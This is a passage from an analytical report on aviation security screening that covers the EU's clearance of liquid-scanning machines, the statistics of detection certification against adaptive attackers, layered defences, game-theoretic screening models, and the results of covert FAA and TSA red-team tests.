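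In March 2025 ECAC adopted an exceptional procedure for recognising outside tests of C3 scanners with larger containers. Britain cleared the Smiths scanner in April. In July it submitted test reports to ECAC for itself, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. The reports covered three configurations with the same new software, 20-71-00, but different trays. ECAC endorsed the reports and cleared all three configurations for containers of up to two litres. In a letter to Smiths, *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), ECAC's programme manager acknowledged "lessons learned" from a difficult period but did not list them.

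The Commission gave its own authorisation on 29 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Around 700 scanners in use or being installed at EU airports* (2025). That was 15 months after the first suspension. The 700 scanners in the headline were spread over 21 member states, but probably far fewer could screen larger bottles. Thompson estimated that all makers had sold about 700 scanners in Europe, including Britain, and that Smiths had sold just over half of them. The Portugal News (2025) reported that a Commission spokesperson warned that the decision did not mean every passenger could carry larger containers, and left it to each airport to inform its passengers.

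Airports welcomed the decision and renewed their criticism. ACI EUROPE pointed out in *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025) that the EU had taken three months longer than Britain to clear the same equipment. Airports with other makers' scanners still did not know when those would be cleared. Jankovec blamed a system that depends on goodwill between states and cannot guarantee that they use the same test methods. The association wants the Commission to run a single EU system for testing and certification, coordinated with Britain and the United States. The Commission had proposed an EU certification system in 2016.

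A year later, the 100 ml limit still applied to all but one of the roughly 40 entries for C3 scanners on ECAC's list of July 2026. The exception was the Smiths scanner with software 20-71-00. The limit also applied to a Leidos scanner that ECAC first listed in May 2026, although the accompanying note mentions only equipment listed before August 2024.

What passengers may carry therefore depends on which scanner and software their airport has. In July 2026, *Flying to France from UK or US?* (Topalidou, 2026) was still warning travellers that the limits differed from airport to airport. In September, ntv's *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg* (2026) reported that one airport was abolishing the 100 ml rule. *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* (Corry, 2026) reported that Shannon, in Ireland, lifted the rule on 7 September after upgrading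 scanners it had installed in 2021. Passengers leaving Shannon can now carry a two-litre bottle in their hand luggage, but the airport they return from may have a lower limit.

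## What does a passed test prove against someone who chooses the attack?

A detector that alarms on 18 of 20 test bombs has an alarm rate of 90 percent in that test. Its probability of detection, the share it would catch if the same trial were repeated endlessly, may be higher or lower, because chance can greatly affect the result of only 20 trials. A detector with a 75 percent probability of detection would still catch 18 or more of 20 about one time in eleven.

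Statisticians therefore calculate the lowest probability of detection that would still give a detector a reasonable chance, usually 5 percent, of doing at least as well as it did in the test. For 18 alarms in 20 trials, that probability is about 72 percent, and testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true figure is at least that high. With 180 alarms in 200 trials, the alarm rate is the same, but the minimum they can claim rises to about 86 percent.

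The calculation is simplest when the detector misses nothing. If its probability of detection is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n detections in a row is pⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.90, testers need enough trials to bring 0.90ⁿ below 0.05. That takes 29 trials, since 0.90ⁿ is 0.052 after 28 and 0.047 after 29. A single miss raises the number required considerably.

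| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| At least 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| At least 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

A short test that allows no misses can easily fail a good detector. One with a true detection rate of 0.95 has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. Larger tests can allow some misses. According to the protocol that the National Research Council published in 1993, testers need 387 bags with explosives to estimate a detection rate of 0.90 to within three percentage points, and about 470 to distinguish a rate of 0.90 from one of 0.85.

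The protocol also recommends running each bag at least six times, so that the test needs fewer bags. Its model test puts 20 explosive samples in six bags each and scans every combination in nine positions, which gives 1,080 readings. These readings are not independent, because if something in a bag makes the scanner miss the explosive in one position, the scanner will probably miss it in others too. The result is therefore as uncertain as that of a test with somewhere between 120 and 1,080 independent trials.

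Retakes also weaken the claim. A machine with a true rate of exactly 0.90 has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 29-trial test by luck. If its maker could submit it ten times without changing it, the chance of at least one pass would be 38 percent. This is an extreme case, because manufacturers normally improve a machine before they bring it back. But the 95 percent figure applies only to a single attempt.

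### Average against minimum

All these calculations assume that future threats resemble the test threats and occur in the same proportions. This assumption can hold well when testers supply the threats. The National Academies reported that in FAA trials of the CTX-5000 SP at San Francisco airport, automatic detection was 102 percent of the rate required for certification, compared with 106 percent in the laboratory. Detection was only slightly lower at the airport, but testers chose the threats in both places.

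Suppose a detector catches nine of ten kinds of threat with probability 0.95 and the tenth with probability 0.40. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, the average detection rate is 0.895, but an attacker who knows about the tenth kind can use it and face a detection rate of 0.40.

More trials do not help, because they reduce only the uncertainty about the average. With 600 trials, the 95 percent interval around the average would run from roughly 0.87 to 0.92, and with 6,000 it would be narrower. The attacker's 0.40 is far outside both intervals.

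A test estimates w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀, where each p is the detection rate for one kind of threat and each w is that kind's share of the test. The testers choose the weights, but an informed attacker puts all the weight on the smallest p and so faces the lowest of the ten rates. An attacker with partial knowledge faces a rate between that minimum and the test's average. For example, one who identifies the weak spot half the time and otherwise picks at random faces a rate of about 0.65.

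The choice of measure also affects what engineers work on. If they raise the nine good detection rates from 0.95 to 0.99, the average goes up to 0.931. If they instead raise the bad one from 0.40 to 0.80, it goes up to 0.935. The two improvements have nearly the same effect on the average, but only the second helps against an informed attacker, whose chance of being detected doubles.

### What a minimum for each category adds

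The 1993 protocol suggested that the FAA weight each threat and set a minimum for the weighted average detection rate. The FAA's final criteria added a minimum for each category of explosive. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies And Third Party Involvement with Advancements* (Martz and Crawford, 2011) describes TSA's rule for checked-bag scanners. The detection rate must exceed a threshold x in every category, and the average over all categories must exceed a higher threshold y.

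The detector in the example above would fail this test if x were above 0.40, which is an improvement. But an attacker who knows the weakest category has to beat only x, so the higher figure, y, is of little use in estimating that attacker's chances.

Testing each category separately also takes many more trials. Each InVision scanner's published results rest on 600 threat trials. If a test of that size covered ten categories equally, each category would get 60 trials. Catching all 60 would demonstrate a detection rate of about 0.95 in that category, and a single miss would lower that to 0.92. The real number of categories is secret, so outsiders can't do this calculation for an actual certificate.

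A category's detection rate is an average over the materials in it. Suppose the required detection rate x is 0.80 and a category has four variants, three with a detection rate of 0.95 and one with 0.50. The category average is about 0.84, so the machine passes, but the attacker picks the fourth variant. Testers could divide the category further, but each new category needs its own trials, and testers eventually run out of time, samples or knowledge of which variants exist.

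The test establishes no minimum performance against threats outside the list. The list has always reflected what seemed feasible to detect as well as what attackers might do. In its 1998 notice on detonators, the FAA explained that it had focused its early research on finding main explosive charges because that looked most technically feasible, and the 1993 criteria came out of that work.

According to Martz and Crawford, the American laboratory also looks for weak spots after certification by testing particular configurations and locations of explosives. They describe this test's acceptance criteria as subjective. That is probably unavoidable, because a search for the worst case has no natural population to sample from, so testers cannot attach a confidence level to the result. If skilled people search hard and find nothing, that is good evidence, but its strength depends on their skill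 and how long they searched.

### Repeated attempts

The discussion so far has assumed a single attempt. At a detection rate of 0.90, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.90¹⁰, or 35 percent. If failed attempts carry no penalty, an attacker with ten attempts therefore has a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. To hold that chance to 10 percent, the detector would need a detection rate of nearly 0.99.

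If the first failure ends in arrest, the attacker gets one try, and the chance of success is only 10 percent. The detector is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what happens after the alarm.

Most real situations lie between these extremes. Suppose half the attackers caught on each attempt get away and try again. An attacker who keeps trying then has an 18 percent chance of eventually getting through. If nine in ten get away, the chance is 53 percent. Even a modest risk of arrest therefore greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success, but a certification test doesn't measure that risk. This also limits any comparison with AI systems, where a refused request often has no consequences for the user.

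Arrest is a weaker protection against organisations. A group can send three people at once, so that arresting one comes too late to stop the others. If each faces a detection rate of 0.90, the chance that at least one gets through is 27 percent.

The assumption of independence matters here too. If a detector always responds the same way to the same item, ten identical attempts are no better than one. But attackers can also vary their attempts and learn from them. Against the detector with nine detection rates of 0.95 and one of 0.40, an attacker who could try each kind once without penalty would have a 75 percent chance of at least one success, and would probably learn which kind to use from then on. Two attempts with the kind it detects least often would give an 84 percent chance.

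### Layers of security

Airports rely on more than a single detector. After the failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, an article in International Airport Review on TSA's approach warned that "our adversary is adaptive and will engineer around static defenses". TSA's answer was to use several defences in a row, called layers of security. The article described their combined value as "multiplied".

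Multiplying the layers' miss rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 20 percent of threats, the share that gets past both depends on how much their misses overlap.

| Relation between the misses | Threats that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| The layers never miss the same item | 0% |
| Independent | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12% |
| The layers always miss the same items | 20% |

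The second layer adds nothing in the last row. Testing each layer separately cannot show which row applies, because each layer misses 20 percent in all four rows.

Kobza and Jacobson (1996), in *Addressing the Dependency Problem in Access Security System Architecture Design*, called dependence between devices a critical practical issue in judging airport security and found no earlier results on it. They defined a measure of dependence for two devices and worked out how it changes the system's errors. Some kinds of dependence are desirable because, as the first row shows, two devices that miss different things work better together than two independent ones. A buyer may therefore want a second machine that works on a different principle, even if it is less accurate on its own.

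An adaptive attacker raises the combined miss rate. Suppose half of the test threats are easy and half are hard, and each of two layers misses 5 percent of the easy ones and 35 percent of the hard ones, independently of the other layer within each kind. Each layer misses 20 percent on average, and multiplying those averages gives a combined miss rate of 4 percent. The actual rate is about 6 percent, because both layers do badly on the same kind of threat. An attacker who uses only hard threats gets past both layers about 12 percent of the time, three times the rate from multiplying the averages.

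Layers can also interfere with each other. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) gives the example of officers who watch passengers for suspicious behaviour. If screening makes innocent people agitated, the signs these officers look for are harder to pick out. In 1999 the National Academies argued for assessing equipment as part of the whole security system, because each unit has to work with the others.

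Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, estimate how likely all the layers of security together are to stop an attack. They start from TSA's list of 21 layers, drop five that they do not count against a bomb carried by a passenger, and add the possibilities that the bomb is defective and that the aircraft survives the explosion. They then estimate the chance that each of these 18 layers would stop a determined terrorist organisation, such as 15 percent for intelligence and 30 percent for checkpoint screening. Multiplying the chances of getting past each layer gives the attackers a 6.9 percent chance of success, so the layers together stop 93.1 percent of attempts.

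Few data support these rates. Stewart and Mueller chose verbal judgements such as "probably not" and converted them into percentages. They then varied the rates to test how much this matters, and the total moved surprisingly little. Even if checkpoint screening stopped nobody, the remaining layers would stop 90.1 percent of attempts. If the rates of all the measures before boarding were halved, the total would be 85.6 percent.

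They also defend the assumption of independence, pointing out that a sniffer dog performs the same whether or not there is an air marshal on board. They concede some exceptions, such as passengers who might be slower to tackle a bomber if they knew a marshal was on the flight, but think these make little difference.

This defence covers only one source of dependence, in which one layer changes how another performs. Layers that don't affect each other can still share a blind spot, and an attacker can look for a plan that gets past several of them at once. On Stewart and Mueller's own figures, a plan that got past all 12 measures before boarding would have a 23 percent chance of success, more than three times their estimate. Most of the remaining protection would come from the chance that the bomb fails or the aircraft survives.

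Stewart and Mueller do consider adaptation. In one scenario, a plan completely evades intelligence, the police and the watch lists. The share of attempts stopped drops from 93.1 to 88.6 percent, which raises the attackers' chance of success by about two-thirds, from 6.9 to 11.4 percent. But they add that such a plan would need a more complicated bomb. If that raises the chance of a defective bomb from 35 to 50 percent, the share stopped rises to 91.2 percent. Evading one layer often makes an attack more likely to fail at another, and an analysis of the evaded layer alone leaves this out.

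### Screening as a game

Researchers disagree about whether to assign probabilities to terrorists' choices, as Rios and Rios Insua describe. Ezell and colleagues defend conventional risk assessment, which treats an attack much like an equipment failure, while Cox and Brown warn against modelling deliberate acts as random events.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the best ways to divide a limited budget between sites that face chance events and between sites that face a strategic opponent. Against chance, it is best to concentrate the money on priority sites. The best policy is different against an opponent, who can choose to attack a site the defender has neglected.

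Game theory, the mathematics of decisions by parties who react to one another, can model how an attacker reacts to screening. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) worked with TSA on a "threat screening game" for airport passengers, described in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. The screener commits to a plan for assigning passengers to combinations of machines, partly at random. The attacker observes the plan, but not the outcome of each random draw, and then picks a time, a category of passenger to pose as and a method of attack. The screener looks for the plan whose worst outcome is least bad.

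An invented example shows why randomness helps. There are two screening procedures, A and B, and two kinds of attack.

| Plan | Detection of attack 1 | Detection of attack 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes through A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Everyone goes through B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 40% go through A and 60% through B, at random | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

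All three plans have the same average, so a test with equal numbers of each attack could not distinguish them. But the random plan doubles the minimum compared with A alone, without any improvement to the machines. The attacker knows the proportions but not which procedure will be used, and has no reason to prefer either attack.

The full model is much larger because it also includes the machines' limited capacity and the real passengers who fill the queues. Brown and colleagues also let the harm from an attack vary by flight, and assume that some attackers can't choose their risk category because TSA assigns it. They tested their method on randomly generated games, and each result is an average over 30 games. Plans that used both a passenger's risk level and flight did better than plans that used risk level alone, which left some flights poorly protected. Because the stakes in these games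 were random numbers, the results do not measure how much safer a real airport would become.

Later papers dealt with practical limits. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) offers a faster method than the 2016 one, which it says could handle 110 flights an hour when 220 can leave Atlanta. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticises the earlier models for fixing the plan for a whole hour and assuming that passengers arrive at a convenient rate. Its version adjusts to queues as they form. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), researchers have tested screening games on real airport data.

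TSA has used related ideas for planning. Kiekintveld, Cullen and Steigerwald helped develop GUARDS, a program built with the agency to allocate its resources across hundreds of security activities at more than 400 airports.

These models depend on detection tests, so they cannot replace them. Brown and colleagues' model takes as given a detection rate for every combination of machines against every method of attack. If the rates for combinations come from multiplying single-machine results, the problem of dependence comes back. The methods of attack are also a fixed list, so the "worst case" is only the worst on that list. A screener can use game theory to plan around known strengths and weaknesses against an attacker who also knows them, but game theory cannot supply the detection rate for an attack that nobody has tested.

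### What a fixed list is still good for

Few attackers know as much as these calculations assume. According to a RAND working paper, terrorist organisations have a record of "learning their way around" new security measures, but Stewart and Mueller stress that most terrorists are generally incompetent, particularly in complicated plots. For an attacker acting alone, they assume that police and intelligence services are half as effective, but that checkpoint screening stops 45 percent and that 80 percent of bombs are defective. On these assumptions, the layers stop 97.9 percent of attempts.

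A test on a fixed list of explosives has considerable value against an attacker who knows nothing about the scanner and uses a well-known explosive because it was the one they could get. The scanner will detect that explosive at roughly the rate measured in the laboratory, while a machine that had never passed such a test might miss even this attack. The test is least informative about attackers who have good information and the skill to act on it. They are probably a small minority, though the most dangerous one.

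A fixed list also lets a buyer compare products fairly. According to Martz and Crawford, the American laboratory preserves its test bags and uses the same sets for every manufacturer. If testers invented new attacks for each machine, a low score could come from a weak detector or from an unusually inventive tester.

Keeping the same bags and threats for longer helps a laboratory compare new machines fairly with older ones, but it also gives manufacturers more chance to tune their software to that set, which makes the test less realistic. A buyer can reduce the problem by keeping the fixed test for comparison, adding a separate search for weak spots, and reporting the results for each category. Ranking machines by their average may put first the one that performs worse in its weakest category.

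Even a detector that stops only the listed attacks changes what a capable opponent has to do. Neeman (2017), in *Deterrence, Hardening and Displacement*, argued that aviation security organisations aim to shift the threat temporarily towards other methods or targets. The new method may need more skill or carry a greater risk of failure, like the more complicated bomb in Stewart and Mueller's scenario. The detector may also never have been tested against it.

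## What have covert tests at airports found?

Unlike laboratory certification of a machine, a covert test at a working airport measures the machines, officers and procedures together. Since 1978, American testers have reported miss rates from 13 to 100 percent. The table lists the main rounds of testing, where "official" means a government body published the figure.

| Date | Testers | What they tested | Number of tests | Threats missed | Status of the figure |
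|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | FAA inspectors | X-ray screening of cabin bags | About 700 | 13% | Official |
| 1986 | FAA inspectors | Checkpoints | 2,419 | 20% | Official |
| 1996 | FAA Red Team | Checked bags of US airlines at Frankfurt | 31 | 100% | Official |
| 1998 | FAA Red Team | Checkpoints | Not given | 85% or more in most cases | A former team leader's account |
| Reported in 2007 | TSA | Checkpoints | Not given | 75% | Leaked |
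| 2011 | DHS inspector general | Body scanners | Secret | Secret | None published |
| 2014 | DHS inspector general | Checked bags | Secret | Secret, but no better than in 2009 | None published |
| 2015 | DHS inspector general | Body scanners and the officers who work with them | 70 | 96% | Leaked |
| 2017 | DHS inspector general | Checkpoints | Secret | More than 70%, perhaps 80% | Leaked |

### Inspectors with standard test objects

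From January 1973, US airlines had to screen all passengers and their cabin bags. They usually hired private security firms to do it, and FAA inspectors checked the screeners by trying to get test objects past them. According to a GAO report reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2001), screeners missed 13 percent of the objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987.

The second figure seems to come from the last four months of 1986. GAO's *FAA Preboard Passenger Screening Test Results* (1987) covers 2,419 tests from that period, in which screeners missed 496 objects, and gives results for individual airports without naming them. Detection rates at 28 major airports ranged from 34 percent (24 of 71 objects) to 99 percent (123 of 124). That gap is too wide to be due to chance, so the national average of 80 percent was a poor guide to any particular airport. GAO reported the FAA's figures without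 validating them.

At the time, the FAA could not punish an airline for poor results because it had no performance standard. GAO reported that in October 1987 the FAA began to require that screeners find every FAA test weapon, with fines for airlines that failed. The fines limited how hard the tests could be, because a fine was legally enforceable only if the test followed fixed criteria that the screening firms knew (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2002). Inspectors had to put the simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could readily see it, so the test did not measure whether screeners could find a bomb that someone had tried to hide.

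### The FAA's Red Team

In 1990, after Lockerbie, the FAA set up a second group of testers who did not have to follow these rules. It was called the Red Team, a term for a group that plays the attacker. Its four to eight members travelled to airports in the US and abroad and tried to get simulated bombs and weapons through as a terrorist might. The transport inspector general found that the team consistently reported high failure rates until it ended after September 11, 2001.

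The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles complaints from government whistleblowers, described covert tests in Frankfurt in 1996. A team planned 60 tests of the X-ray screening of checked bags for US airlines. Screeners missed the simulated bomb in all of the first 13, and the team paused to give the airlines a chance to improve. A few months later, screeners missed another 18 in a row, and the FAA ended the project. If the trials were independent, 31 misses in 31 tests would be unlikely unless the true miss rate was at least 91 percent.

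FAA officials said they had expected this. X-ray machines at the time produced poor black-and-white images, and the officials wanted data that would persuade Congress to pay for explosives detection systems. The result is therefore good evidence of a weakness at Frankfurt, but a poor guide to how other airports would have done.

Most of the Red Team's other figures come from Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, who filed a whistleblower complaint about a month after the September 11 attacks. He blamed the Frankfurt result on inattentive operators, not the machines. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003) told the commission investigating the attacks that the team's 1998 checkpoint results were the inverse of those from FAA field offices. Where a field office reported that screeners found 90 percent of test objects, the Red Team reported about 10 percent. Dzakovic said in *The Paul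 Revere Forum* that guns and bombs got through at least 85 percent of the time in most cases, and 97 percent of the time at one airport.

Neither account includes the number of tests. The contrast with the field offices' results is still plausible, because the two groups were testing different things. According to the Office of Special Counsel, FAA managers had asked for the 1998 tests to find out whether the field offices' results were valid.

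Dzakovic also accused his superiors of suppressing the team's findings. The transport inspector general found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up but confirmed that the FAA had no effective system for acting on the results. After September 11, the inspector general's staff took over covert testing and also found what he called an alarmingly high incidence of failures. Official findings therefore support the claim that screening was poor, but the percentages for 1998 depend on Dzakovic's word.

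One of their disagreements is hard to settle from the published evidence. In August 1999 the Red Team's manager ordered its members to notify local FAA managers before testing the CTX scanners for checked bags, saying he wanted to avoid wasted trips to machines that were out of service. Dzakovic said that both airports he tested after giving notice detected everything, and that results fell back to their usual level when he stopped giving it. The inspector general found slightly more failures after the order than before it. But Dzakovic had soon stopped obeying the order, so the later period also included unannounced tests, and the comparison may not show the effect of advance notice.

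### Results from Europe

The Frankfurt figure comes from American testers and concerns US airlines, so it is weak evidence about European screening in general. Dzakovic gave no numbers for a second major European airport, but he reported that its results in 2000 and 2001 were equally bad even though it had the latest bomb detection equipment. The Red Team needed the host government's permission to test abroad, and several countries refused.

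GAO visited five countries for a report in 2000 and found that, in joint tests with the FAA, screeners in one of them had detected more than twice as many objects as American screeners. All five countries had significantly lower staff turnover than the United States.

### Secret results under TSA

The FAA began to treat its test results as sensitive security information in 1997, and TSA also kept its results secret, but some leaked. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *TSA* (2017) is the transcript of a hearing held in November 2015. At the hearing John Mica, a congressman who had helped write the law that created TSA, recalled a 2007 USA Today report of leaked results, which said screeners had missed dangerous items 75 percent of the time. By 2015 the leaked figure was 95 percent, and TSA had grown from 30,000 screeners to 46,000. Mica concluded that things had got worse.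 But he did not say which airports or how many tests the earlier figure came from, and two leaked figures from different tests cannot establish a trend.

In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening by the DHS inspector general's office since 2004. The public versions give conclusions but no rates. In 2011, testers found significant vulnerabilities in the body scanners then in use. In *TSA*, his written statement for the November hearing, Roth (2015) said the 2011 test was far broader than the famous 2015 test.

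The September 2014 audit of checked baggage is more informative because it compared results over time. The auditors found failures by both machines and people, and concluded that screening had not improved since their 2009 audit, although TSA had since invested about $540 million in equipment and $11 million in training. Because the rates are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the two audits used equally difficult threats.

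The auditors also found that TSA had no process for finding out why a machine had failed a test. Without one, the agency could not tell whether a missed bomb called for new software, a repair or a change in procedure, and could easily spend money on the wrong fix. HSToday describes another of the inspector general's covert tests of checked baggage, which also found weaknesses in staff performance, procedures and equipment. The figures from that test are not public either.

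### The 70 tests of 2015

The best-known result came on 1 June 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The story cited officials briefed on the inspector general's findings. In one test, a metal detector raised an alarm, but officers missed the fake bomb when they patted the tester down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Jeh Johnson, reassigned TSA's acting head the day the story was published.

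The government did not publish the figure. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (September 2015) gave only the purpose of the tests, which was to see how well body scanners, their detection software and the officers identified and resolved possible threats. The number of tests, the names of the airports and the results remained secret.

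Roth testified in November that his office had run multiple tests at each of eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. The testers were auditors from his staff with no special knowledge or training. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport. He said technology, procedures and people had all failed.

Roth's account differs from the ABC report, which described "dozens" of airports and specialised red teams. His is more reliable because he was in charge of the audit and testified under oath. The journalists' errors about the setting also cast some doubt on their number, though it is consistent with everything Roth said in public.

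If the figure of 67 misses in 70 tests is right, the miss rate was 96 percent. Assuming the tests were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 88 to 99 percent. The sample is small, but it is large enough to rule out a checkpoint that catches half of such attempts.

The interval does not apply to American airports as a whole. TSA was responsible for about 450 airports, and nothing public indicates that the auditors picked their eight at random. Tests at the same airport share staff, machines and local habits, so 70 tests at eight airports contain less information than 70 tests at 70 airports would. The interval also does not account for which items the auditors chose or how they decided to carry them. Items that were easier to detect would presumably have produced a lower miss rate.

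Roth's remark about consistency makes the result more worrying. The three detections came from at most three airports, so at least five of the eight detected nothing. With only about nine tests per airport, this is weak evidence about any one of them. But if failure was common at both large and small airports, and with both government and private screeners, the cause was probably something they shared, such as equipment, training or national procedures.

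TSA and the inspector general disagreed about what had failed. Peter Neffenger, who had taken over TSA four months earlier, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the tests concerned one part of the system, the checkpoint body scanners. He said the scanners had not failed and performed as expected when staff used them properly. He mainly blamed pressure to clear passengers quickly, inadequate procedures, and officers who did not fully understand their equipment. Roth insisted that his office had tested the checkpoint as a whole and that the technology was among the failures.

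The two accounts of what the tests covered are partly compatible. The official summary confirms that the tests centred on body scanners, as Neffenger said, but they also covered what officers did after an alarm. Outsiders cannot tell which man is right about whether the scanners missed threats that they should have detected, because the results of each test are secret.

### The 2017 tests

The inspector general's staff tested checkpoints again and reported in September 2017. *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2017), the one-paragraph public summary, mentions eight recommendations and weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures, but gives no detection rates.

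Two news outlets reported unofficial failure rates after a secret briefing to Congress in November. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quoted a source who said that screening had failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the rate was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." CBS News' *TSA screenings fail to spot weapons most of the time, agency says* put the rate at more than 70 percent. A rate between 70 and 80 percent would fit both reports.

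ABC's source also said that the results were better than in 2015. If the testers had again made 70 attempts and succeeded in 56, the drop from 67 would be hard to attribute to chance. But the number of tests is secret, and the two rounds may not have used the same mix of threats. The 2015 tests centred on body scanners, while the 2017 summary refers to checkpoint screening equipment in general. The better results could therefore reflect improved checkpoints or easier tests.

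### Were the testers too good?

TSA's leaders have often answered bad results by pointing to the testers' skill. In 2013 a member of TSA's own red team got a fake bomb through Newark airport despite a pat-down. John Pistole, then head of TSA, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the tester had hidden it skilfully and that TSA used the failure to train officers around the country. Fishel and colleagues quote him calling the red team "super terrorists" who knew TSA's procedures exactly and could do things that even the best terrorists could not.

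Tests by insiders show roughly how bad the worst case is. Most attackers will do less well than they do. Insiders also make good trainers, since officers who see only easy cases learn little.

Special training does not explain the 2015 results, because the testers were auditors who had none. The same may be true of 2017. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* quotes a source who said that the inspector general had used secretaries and administrative workers. If office staff can get through most of the time, an attacker does not need exceptional skill to do the same.

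Roth's description covers the people who walked through the checkpoint, but someone in his office had to design the tests. He said that his auditors had unfettered access to the information they needed, so the planners may have known more about TSA's procedures than most attackers could find out, even if the people who carried out the tests did not. How much this helped is not public.

### From a missed test item to a successful attack

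Another defence is that getting a bomb past the checkpoint is only one step in an attack. A real attacker must also obtain a working bomb, avoid the attention of police and intelligence services, and set the bomb off on board. DHS officials made this argument in 2015 when they pointed to other layers of security, such as sniffer dogs.

In their rough model, Stewart and Mueller assume that the checkpoint stops 30 percent of attackers and calculate that all the layers together stop 93.1 percent. If the checkpoint stops only 4 percent, as in the leaked results, the total falls to about 90.5 percent. The aircraft is still fairly well protected, but the attackers' chance of success rises by more than a third, from 6.9 to about 9.5 percent.

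Roth doubted that the other layers could make up for a weak checkpoint, and concluded that there was "no easy substitute for the checkpoint". Intelligence had stopped some plots that screening might have missed, including the 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. But 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence services, and in most other cases the services had either been unaware of the attackers or misjudged them.

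TSA had let randomly chosen passengers use faster lanes with lighter screening. It had planned extra measures to compensate, but Roth reported that these were often absent. A calculation that counts every planned layer of security will overstate the protection if staff do not carry out some of them.

### Deterrence

Screening may also deter attacks. Bruce Schneier, a security expert and frequent critic of TSA, argued in 2008 that screeners do not have to find everything, because someone caught with a bomb or a gun faces the police and possibly arrest. Screeners only have to be good enough that no terrorist would base a plot on getting a weapon past them. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), Schneier concluded that a 95 percent failure rate did not meet even this standard, because attackers could plan on getting through.

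Suppose a plot requires four people to carry weapons through airport security separately, and a single arrest would expose it. The chance that all four get through depends heavily on the miss rate.

| Miss rate | Chance that all four get through |
|---|---|
| 20% (as in the FAA's tests of 1986) | 0.2% |
| 80% (as ABC suggested for 2017) | 41% |
| 96% (as in the leaked results of 2015) | 85% |

Even a checkpoint that misses four in five would make this plot more likely to fail than to succeed. This is one reason a drop in the miss rate from 96 to 80 percent, if it was real, would matter more than it sounds. A lone attacker would still get through four times out of five.

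An outsider with the test results would calculate these odds, but deterrence depends on what attackers believe, and some of them do research. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 3* describes how al-Qaeda's agents observed airport security firsthand, took surveillance flights and refined their plan based on what they learned. People who prepare this thoroughly may notice a weak checkpoint. Others may judge only by the uniforms and machines, or by the news. If they rely on the news, a leaked failure rate of 95 percent could reduce deterrence for years after the checkpoints had improved.

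Pistole told the House in 2013 that every attempt on a US commercial aircraft since September 11 had begun abroad, and he credited the changes to security at home. This is some evidence that security deters attackers from using American airports, but a shortage of capable terrorists inside the United States or better police work could also explain it. Attacks from American airports were rare in the 1990s too, when the Red Team was reporting high failure rates year after year. There have been too few attempts to tell these explanations apart with any confidence.

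Pistole also said that officers found an average of four guns a day. The checkpoint therefore keeps some weapons off aircraft, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from that figure without knowing how many guns got through. People who forget they are carrying a gun are also easier to catch than people who have hidden one.

### Value for money

Auditors found no improvement in checked baggage screening after TSA invested more than $550 million in it between 2009 and 2014. TSA also spent about $878 million from 2007 to 2012 on officers who watch passengers for signs of stress or deception. Roth's office found that TSA could not show that this programme was cost-effective, and GAO concluded from an analysis of more than 400 studies that the signs might not identify dangerous people.

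Stewart and Mueller argue that governments should compare a security measure's cost with the risk it removes. In their model, a checkpoint that stops 30 percent of attackers lowers an attempt's chance of success by about three percentage points. If a successful attack costs $50 billion and checkpoints cost $5 billion a year (figures chosen only for illustration), the checkpoints save an expected $1.5 billion or so per attempt and pay for themselves if there are three or four attempts a year. If they stop only 4 percent of attackers, they save about $0.2 billion per attempt, and there must be around 25 attempts a year to justify their cost.

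There have been far fewer attempts than that, but this doesn't settle whether checkpoints are worth having, because the calculation leaves out the attacks they deter. Even a poor checkpoint is worth having if dozens of people a year would attempt attacks without checkpoints, while a good one may not be if almost nobody would. Covert tests can't measure this deterrent effect, because auditors try to get through whatever the risk.

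Covert tests are more useful for deciding whether to spend more on a checkpoint that already exists. Jennifer Grover, a GAO director, told the committee in 2015 that her office's question came down to "Does the program work? And how do you know?" TSA could answer that for a new scanner or training course by running the same covert tests before and after introducing it, with enough trials to detect a change.

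## How do machines and human screeners miss threats together?

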